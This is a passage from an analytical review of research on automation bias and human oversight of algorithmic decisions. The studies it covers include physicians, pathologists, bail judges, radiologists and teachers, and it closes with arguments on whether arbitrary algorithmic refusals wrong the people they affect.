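These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, in which the second group received wrong advice. That group would then have diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly (90.5 − 2 × 14.4).

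Some of these physicians may never have opened the advice, so 62% is not exactly the rate at which they caught errors. The rest is not all automation bias either. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, and a physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone could get it right with correct advice and wrong without it. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

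The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* avoids part of this problem by recording each person's judgement without the AI. Its 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task with the AI two weeks later. The AI's errors were real. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast-cancer images, and it made many mistakes on about half of the study's images, which came from several collections.

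In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% mark moved to the wrong side, matching the AI. The rate was higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include estimates where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

The AI also moved experts from the wrong side of the 25% cut-off to the correct one in 29 cases. Experts therefore lost more correct classifications than they gained, even though the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The cut-off matters because 25% is the minimum tumour content for a common form of DNA sequencing. A laboratory that tracked only the average error would see an improvement and miss the extra mistakes at the cut-off.

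Experts made half of the estimates under a ten-second limit. Wrong AI advice caused them to reverse their judgment equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 26% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure how often that happens.

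### Advice that discriminates

Advice can also be wrong because of the factors the algorithm uses. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

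A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. They also discriminated against Italians. The professionals did not follow either AI closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two levels higher. This modest influence on each choice was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender gap.

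The professionals may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In tests by Gaudeul and colleagues, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (over 91% compared with under 85%), and most professionals would have earned more by always following either AI. The researchers also interviewed 13 participants and found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A better warning would not help a reviewer who understands the problem but does not think it is their job to act on it.

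### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may mislead a doctor as easily as one from a computer. If so, an experiment that gives people bad automated advice and counts their mistakes measures the effect of bad advice, and that effect may not depend on the advice being automated.

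Testing whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person requires giving everyone the same wrong advice and varying only its label. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this in Dutch experiments, using predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and found that participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to a person. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of the prediction's source.

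Sele and Chugunova made a similar comparison, since their human and algorithmic recommendations for each student never differed by more than two percentiles. Participants were equally likely to change either kind, but when they did, they moved the human recommendations about 0.9 percentiles further than the algorithmic ones, on an average adjustment of roughly 11 percentiles. This is statistically significant evidence of slightly more deference to the algorithm.

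The trials with physicians and pathologists do not test the objection, because all the wrong advice in them came from a machine. They would have needed another group that received the same text presented as a colleague's opinion. Comparison with a group that received no advice, as in the studies Goddard pooled, cannot separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its source.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that people trust machines more than they trust colleagues. Agencies that rely on reviewers still have a problem, because a wrongly refused family goes without benefits even if the reviewer would have believed a human expert too. A faulty program can also repeat one mistake across thousands of files. But if reviewers trust advice about equally whether it is labelled as coming from a computer or a person, teaching them that computers are fallible will probably help less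 than giving them better evidence about the case.

### Deciding before seeing the output

The staff who use RisCanvi see the tool's assessment first, then press a button to either validate or modify it. They never record a judgment of their own. An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique, and the experiments on anchoring had given them reason to expect it to work.

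In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students would notice when an AI malfunctioned. Participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% over the first ten recordings, 60% over the next ten, 50% over the ten after that, and zero over the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

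Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of those wrong outputs. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help people reject its wrong outputs. In the last block, people who answered first rejected 52% of the wrong outputs, while people who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65%. Each group had 24 people, so this is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

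When people decided before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of their initial answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial answers did fall. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

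A short calculation shows why a sensible physician might switch. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right:

P(AI is right, given disagreement) = (0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The physician should therefore defer to the AI. If the AI is right only half the time, the same formula gives 0.20, and the physician should keep their own decision. Deciding first supplies a second opinion, but which opinion the physician follows still depends on how accurate they think the AI is.

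Counting the disagreements could have corrected that belief. This physician should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about 22% of cases, but someone who classified eight of the last ten recordings correctly would have disagreed with the AI eight times. If the AI were as accurate as advertised, eight or more disagreements would occur in about one of every 5,500 sets of ten cases. However, participants judged one recording at a time, and nobody showed them a running total. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such patterns.

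The AI declined much faster than in most real failures, and participants could not examine a patient or see other test results. Deciding first may work better when the reviewer can gather evidence that the AI lacks. It may also preserve skills that people would lose if they always started from the AI's answer.

### Explanations

Results so far on whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong scores are discouraging. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, with or without an explanation. The explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations. Officers followed advice that matched their own professional intuition, which protects against wrong advice only when that intuition is right.

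Other studies show that explanations are not enough, but do not measure how much they help. Everyone who used an AI in the European Commission experiment could see how gender had affected the grades, and those with the discriminatory AI followed it anyway. The pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected, but it led some of them to the wrong side of the 25% mark. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased diagnostic tool lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, despite its explanations.

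Whether an explanation helps workers catch a wrong score depends largely on what it contains. A worker can learn how the model weighs its inputs from a chart showing that "previous reports to the hotline" lowered a family's score. If the display also shows "previous reports: 0", a worker who has just read about three of them can see that the input is wrong. The Allegheny tool displayed neither. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs. But they also think workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, and so missed more errors.

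### Training and experience

The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so we do not know whether the training reduced the effect.

Evidence is mixed on whether professional experience helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so experts with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five. Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better detection, since a person can also reject correct advice. In the study of physicians who listened to heart sounds, accounting for experience did not change the results.

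The hotline workers' experience may have mattered because they had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, a county's workers could catch wrong scores reliably in the first years, then gradually catch fewer as staff turned over, even if the tool stayed the same. Training new workers on cases without scores could help guard against this, though none of these studies tested it.

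### Accuracy figures and warnings

In the heart-sound study, the advertised 96% may have done harm. It was the same for every recording and became badly out of date, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Even with an accurate overall figure, a reviewer can only judge how much to rely on the system in general, not which of today's 40 files contains the mistake.

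Reviewers' own confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second look. The pathologists were more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more in the estimates they felt surest about. An office that rechecks only low-confidence decisions would miss mistakes in cases where the AI had raised its staff's confidence.

The most encouraging remedy is to warn reviewers about individual cases. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.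 Each numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the improvement on those cases would be about 15 points. The interval includes gains too small to matter much in practice.

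The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped. The light is more likely to have helped, because it was the only part that changed from case to case.

The result also leaves open whether physicians became more vigilant or just deferred to a more accurate machine. A physician who drops a diagnosis because the light is red, without rechecking the case notes, has deferred to the light. This improves the outcome as long as the light is right, but a green light beside a wrong diagnosis would give the same physician even less reason to check the notes. A future trial could test this by showing green lights beside some of the planted errors.

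Planted errors may also make this kind of warning look more effective than it is. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so nothing made the other three models likely to repeat them. Models can share mistakes that arise naturally, like the wrong chest X-ray diagnoses in the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, and a light based on disagreement would not turn red for those patients.

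For scores that vary arbitrarily, the warning is a better fit, because it serves the same purpose as showing the reviewer a range of scores from equally good models.

### What separates caught errors from missed ones

Some of these results can be compared with earlier ones as rough catch rates, but the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Wrong output | Share rejected | What the reviewer could check it against |
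|---|---|---|
| Emissions figure with a slip such as a wrong digit (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | The company's table |
| Emissions figure that was wrong under the reporting rules (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | The same kind of table, with knowledge of the rules |
| Heart sound, last ten recordings (Schlicker and colleagues) | 58% (guessing: 50%) | The recording |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 43% | The call and the original records |
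| Cockpit instruction contradicted by the instruments (Skitka) | 35% | Instruments known to be right |

The figure for the mandatory label understates the workers' skill, because some of the families who wrongly received it needed an investigation anyway.

Reviewers need independent information to catch an error, and they need to consult it. The hotline workers had a source that the fault had not affected, whereas the people forecasting test results had only the model's own inputs. Skitka's students, who were flying the simulator at the same time, rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions even though they had perfect instruments.

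Errors are also easier to catch when they look implausible. A wrong digit stands out when compared with its source table, while a figure that breaks a reporting rule looks like any other figure. A risk score of 2 looks wrong for a call about an injured toddler, but a job candidate's score of 68 instead of 72 does not, because both are believable for the same CV. Reviewers therefore struggle to catch the small variations that most often make outcomes near a cut-off arbitrary.

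The recommendations that misled the groups of physicians were wrong half the time, whereas a system in daily use might be wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers have less reason to check when errors are rare, so these experiments may overstate how many errors they would catch at work. Frequent errors can also go undetected, as they did in the heart-sound study.

When errors are rare, a reviewer's rejections are also more likely to be mistaken. In the first block of that study, the AI was right about 90% of the recordings, but the physicians' final accuracy was 81%. If they caught wrong answers at the 58% rate of the last block, they must have rejected about 16% of the right ones. At those rates, reviewers handling 1,000 cases from a system with a 2% error rate would reject about 12 wrong outputs and 156 correct ones.

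## When reviewers override the score

Rejecting an algorithm's correct outputs lowers accuracy and can also make decisions less consistent. If two physicians wrongly reject different outputs, a patient's diagnosis depends on who is on duty. Deferring less to the algorithm therefore does not by itself make decisions less arbitrary.

Suppose two bail judges each override 30% of recommendations at random. They reach different results whenever one overrides and the other does not:

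0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

For 42% of arrestees, the result depends on which judge hears the case. If both judges had followed every recommendation, they would never have disagreed.

Random overrides make the choice of model matter less, but they increase the share of arrestees whose result would change under a different model and judge. An arrestee now has a 70% chance of a signature bond when the printout recommends one and a 30% chance when it recommends cash bail, so algorithmic sensitivity falls from 100 to 40 percentage points. In the invented county, two equally accurate models disagree about 30 of every 100 arrestees. If the county had used the other model and the other judge, 47% of arrestees would have received a different result (0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.58), compared with 30% when judges always follow the recommendation.

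Accuracy falls as well. For a yes-or-no decision:

change in accuracy = r × (2q − 1)

Here r is the share of cases that reviewers override, and q is the share of those cases in which the recommendation was wrong. The county's recommendations are wrong 25% of the time, so overriding at random gives a q of 0.25 and lowers accuracy from 75% to 60%. Overrides improve accuracy only if q is above one half.

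A court can read r from its records, but q is much harder to find. When a judge detains someone against the recommendation, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court.

### Measuring overrides when outcomes are missing

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, and these judges used a version from 2016. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

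Some judges override often only because they accept more risk than the tool's designers did. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, the researchers moved the algorithm's cut-off so that it would also release 90%. The judge and the algorithm then differ only in whom they release. If fewer of the judge's released defendants miss court or are arrested again than the algorithm's, the judge's choices added information.

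This comparison requires an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges worked on a rota, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw. The judges therefore had similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so they used the trend at that point to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants, at 14.7%. They repeated the procedure for defendants below various score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm made the decisions, at each release rate.

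On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 90% estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of 6 points. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 97%, so most judges probably did no better than chance.

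Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. But it would have raised the number of people who missed court or were arrested again from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because judges had released only 83% of defendants.

These results depend on the random assignment of judges and on extending the trend. Without them, the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A more cautious analysis extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and then considered the best and worst cases. At least 87% of judges still did worse.

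Judges might also have cared more about serious crimes than missed hearings. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What set the better judges apart

Every judge had the same tool, but their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Some of that range is sampling error. But if one judge would release 72% of a group of defendants and another would release 95%, they would decide at least 23% of the cases differently, even if they ranked the defendants identically and disagreed only about how much risk to accept. Both policies might be defensible, but which one applied to a defendant would depend on the rota.

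Differences in skill also persisted. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to see what distinguished the better ones. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group is broader than the best 10% of judges, and some of its members may have done worse than the algorithm.

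The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though this estimate is imprecise.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors predicted misconduct.

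The groups also set different conditions for release. Low-skill judges required money bail 10 percentage points more often, even though the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often required supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

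Some judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. The difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant, but release rates clearly fell for judges overall. Misconduct among released defendants did not measurably fall. Some defendants were therefore detained because of an earlier case in the same judge's court, even though the algorithm recommended releasing them.

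### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested which information helped radiologists by controlling what each one saw. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients, and varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that used only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion.

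The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Access to clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the reference diagnosis by 4%. The radiologists thus had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

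Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. Their model can be written in terms of odds:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the radiologist gives the output full weight (b = 1), the odds become 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. With half weight (b = 0.5), the chance rises only to 30%, which is a move in the right direction but too small.

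In the model, a radiologist who underweights the AI's advice but makes no other mistake still does at least as well as without it. Harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. If the AI is responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, its output adds less than a factor of three, but the radiologists behaved as if it were an independent opinion.

This helps explain why the AI's effect depended on how confident its predictions were. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. These gains and losses cancelled out on average.

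Automation neglect can have different causes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Moehring said in an interview that the fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). Radiologists, by contrast, judged the value of their own evidence about right but undervalued the AI's.

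### Overrides that pursue other aims

An override that looks like a mistake can reflect an aim that the score does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac may have found an example in Virginia, which introduced risk scores into felony sentencing in the early 2000s. They found that judges there were lenient towards young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but a judge may also see it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Counting every such override as an error would assume that sentencing should depend only on risk.

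Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem because bail judges in their city could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. They caution that sentencing and university admissions are harder to study because decision-makers there may have several aims.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues' trial of the PSA in Dane County, which began in 2017, appears to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, they found that giving the judge the PSA printout did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have given worse results than leaving the decisions to the judge.

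The Dane County analysis uses the recommendations as issued, including the county's cut-offs, while Angelova and colleagues move the cut-off to match each judge's release rate. A judge can therefore do better than a badly placed cut-off and still rank defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm. The studies also covered different tools and judges, so skill may have differed too.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal risk assessment tools and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They note that judges often override the tools, but there is little evidence about when this helps.

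### Overrides and racial gaps

In Kentucky, overrides contributed to a racial gap in bail decisions. Albright's 2019 study examined these decisions after the state's 2011 law. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap between Black and white defendants grew because judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and because judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often. Albright later showed that the law's lenient recommendations had an effect of their own.

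The second reason can widen a statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If judges in a mostly white county follow lenient recommendations and judges elsewhere do not, white defendants will benefit more on average. Whatever their race, two defendants with the same score can also receive different decisions because they were arrested in different counties.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap in screening decisions. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the county's screening algorithm, introduced in 2016, would have made alone. The difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were screened in was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% under the workers' decisions. Workers told the researchers that they considered the whole case and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations.

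De-Arteaga and colleagues also found smaller disparities in the workers' decisions than under the algorithm alone, but introducing the tool had not measurably changed the existing disparities. The workers appear to have prevented the tool from widening the gap, but this comparison does not show that the tool reduced it. A smaller gap in screening rates also does not establish that workers chose the right families within each group.

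### Teachers who thought they were checking an AI

Reviewers can also correct the same mistake by different amounts depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10 and gave their own mark. The researchers randomly attributed the wrong mark to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. They had written the mistakes themselves, so the experiment tested the effect of the label, not any particular AI.

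In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers did not need to find the errors themselves.

| Wrong mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
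| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas et al. estimate the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the "colleague" label. The raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, though that estimate is much less precise.

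The experiment qualifies the Dutch studies in which people deferred equally to algorithms and human experts. People may defer more to a machine than to a person only when the error runs in one direction, and that direction may differ between settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that in Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were mistakenly too high. The Greek teachers, by contrast, were more willing to leave a harsh mark in place if it seemed to come from a machine.

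Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered questions about competence only after giving their marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even in the harsh version. Whatever the reason, two students with identical answers could receive different marks because of a label that was irrelevant to the quality of their work.

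### Information, noise and the override rate

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a useful way to separate good overrides from bad ones. An algorithm uses only recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge can also respond to relevant facts missing from the data and to distractions, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Discretion adds information when the judge responds to the missing facts and noise when the judge responds to the distractions.

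Angelova and colleagues modeled how judges usually decided, based only on the facts available to the algorithm, and compared the model's predictions with the judges' real decisions. High-skill judges did better than their own usual pattern, so their departures from it contained useful information. Low-skill judges did worse, and would have made fewer mistakes by applying their own habits consistently.

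Reviewers also have to give useful information the right weight, and the radiologists did not do this with the AI's predictions. A call worker has a good reason to override a low score when a caller says a child is injured, but three false alarms in a row are not a good reason to screen out the next family.

An average override rate cannot show which kind of override an office has. In the invented county, the system is right in 75 of 100 cases. Suppose two reviewers each override 30 of the 100 recommendations, and that having a telephone number is unrelated to whether a recommendation is right:

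| How the reviewers choose their overrides | Errors corrected by each | Correct recommendations reversed by each | Correct decisions by each | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond to the same relevant evidence | 20 | 10 | 85 | 0 |
| Each overrides at random | 7.5 | 22.5 | 60 | 42 |
| Both override when the file lacks a telephone number | 7.5 | 22.5 | 60 | 0 |

The override rate is 30% in every row. Comparing the two reviewers' decisions would reveal the random overrides but not the telephone rule, which both reviewers apply consistently. That rule is arbitrary in the other sense, because it gives no reason for the decision.

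Evidence from real offices also shows that an override rate does not reliably indicate how good a reviewer's judgment is. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Among the bail judges, override rates had no clear relationship to skill. Telling all the city's judges to override less would have restrained the few whose overrides improved decisions as well as the many whose overrides made them worse.

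## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects

A lender may turn down an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, so that the applicant loses the loan for no reason that bears on repayment. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this is usually not an injustice. In their view, a single arbitrary refusal by a private lender or employer wrongs nobody, and the moral problem begins when a person meets the same refusal across a whole sector.

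### Creel and Hellman's argument

Creel and Hellman first consider an applicant's possible complaint that the decision was unpredictable. That complaint has force only if the lender invited people to rely on something, for instance by advertising its criteria. The wrong is then closer to a broken promise. Algorithms rarely lack rules, although the applicant may be unable to understand them. Creel and Hellman think explanations matter for other reasons. An explanation can expose a forbidden ground such as race, show people what to improve, or let someone whose file wrongly lists a bankruptcy correct the error.

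The remaining complaint is that the decision was unreasonable. Creel and Hellman call a decision arbitrary in this sense when it comes from a method ill-suited to the decider's own aims. They do not also require the decision to serve the public or the applicant, because if a lender had a duty to serve them, failing to do so would be wrong as a breach of that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. Every method makes mistakes, so one mistake does not make a method arbitrary. The method has to be a poor choice over many cases, judged on the evidence the lender had.

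The rest of the argument is short:

1. An arbitrary refusal comes from a method that serves the lender's own aims badly.
2. Nobody owes it to other people to pursue their own aims efficiently.
3. The refusal therefore does not wrong the applicant, unless it also breaks a promise or rests on a forbidden ground.
4. Exclusion from many important opportunities does serious harm, and such harm needs a justification.
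5. A method that serves the lender's aims has at least a weak justification, but an arbitrary method has none.
6. Arbitrary exclusion across a sector is therefore morally wrong.

On this view, refusing someone a loan because of their race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary. It would still be wrong if race correlated with something the lender wants to predict. It can also be wrong for lenders across a sector to exclude someone based on an accurate model, if the harm outweighs what the lenders gain.

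This definition does not cover every irrelevant difference. A lender that picks one of two equally accurate models uses a method that suits its aims as well as the alternative, so its refusals are not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. They still think such cases matter at scale. A lender with no reason to prefer either model could vary its choice with little or no loss, so shutting the same people out everywhere is hard to justify.

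### Ten employers and one score

Suppose ten employers assess a well-qualified candidate, and each has a 0.5 chance of wrongly rejecting them. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the candidate is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten follow the same score, and it has a 0.5 chance of being wrong, the probability is 0.5.

On average, five of the ten employers accept the candidate whether or not they share a score. With a shared score, however, either all ten accept or none do. This matters because a first job offer usually changes a person's life far more than a tenth offer does.

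The employers can keep a person in charge and still produce this result. Ten recruiters who always defer to the same vendor's score are, in effect, one decider. If each recruiter instead overrides the score at random with probability r, then

chance that all ten reject = 0.5 × (1 − r)¹⁰ + 0.5 × r¹⁰

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Shared score, no overrides | 50% |
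| Shared score, 10% random overrides | 17% |
| Shared score, 20% random overrides | 5% |
| Shared score, 30% random overrides | 1.4% |
| Independent judgments | 0.1% |

Even overrides that contain no information scatter the outcomes, but this remedy makes decisions less accurate overall, as in the bail example. Each employer that stops using the shared score and judges independently halves the risk if the others always follow it.

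The effect depends on how far reviewers defer. In the study by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers responded so little to the displayed score that, on the best estimate, few decisions would have been linked if several universities had shared one model. Where reviewers do defer, buying from different vendors may not be enough to prevent such links. Creel and Hellman warn that models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

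### Whether one refusal can be a wrong

Creel and Hellman's conclusion about single refusals is least convincing for public bodies. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that governments often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis. They trace this duty to the government's monopoly over some important decisions. A family that loses its benefits, for example, cannot apply to a competing welfare agency. One refusal therefore amounts to the complete exclusion that Creel and Hellman object to, so by their argument, a public body has reason to avoid arbitrary methods.

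Private firms usually have no such legal duty, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think a firm making a serious decision about someone owes that person a justification, out of respect for the person's interests. Few people would accept a lender that flipped a coin, even if they could go to another lender. Barocas and his coauthors argue that a firm's power over people must be legitimate, meaning that people have grounds to accept how the firm uses it, and that legitimacy depends on rules that are reasoned as well as consistent.

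This challenges the inference that an arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the applicant because it is merely inefficient. An applicant can complain that the lender used its power over them without a reason it could offer them, and this complaint doesn't depend on the lender having a duty to make more money. Creel and Hellman could reply that the wrong is then disrespect, not arbitrariness. But if respect requires a reason, an arbitrary refusal is disrespectful because it lacks one, so the two complaints are hard to separate.

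When models are equally accurate, a lender can only partly meet the demand for reasons. Accuracy is a reason for using a scoring system, but not for choosing the model that refused a particular applicant a loan. People may reasonably disagree about whether the reason for using a scoring system is enough for that applicant.

A person may also have a claim to a decision on the merits of their own case. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for a state-provided caregiver that had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The system applied its rule consistently, but the form had no place to record the amputation, which was the fact that mattered most. A reviewer with authority to consider it could have based the decision on the person's needs.

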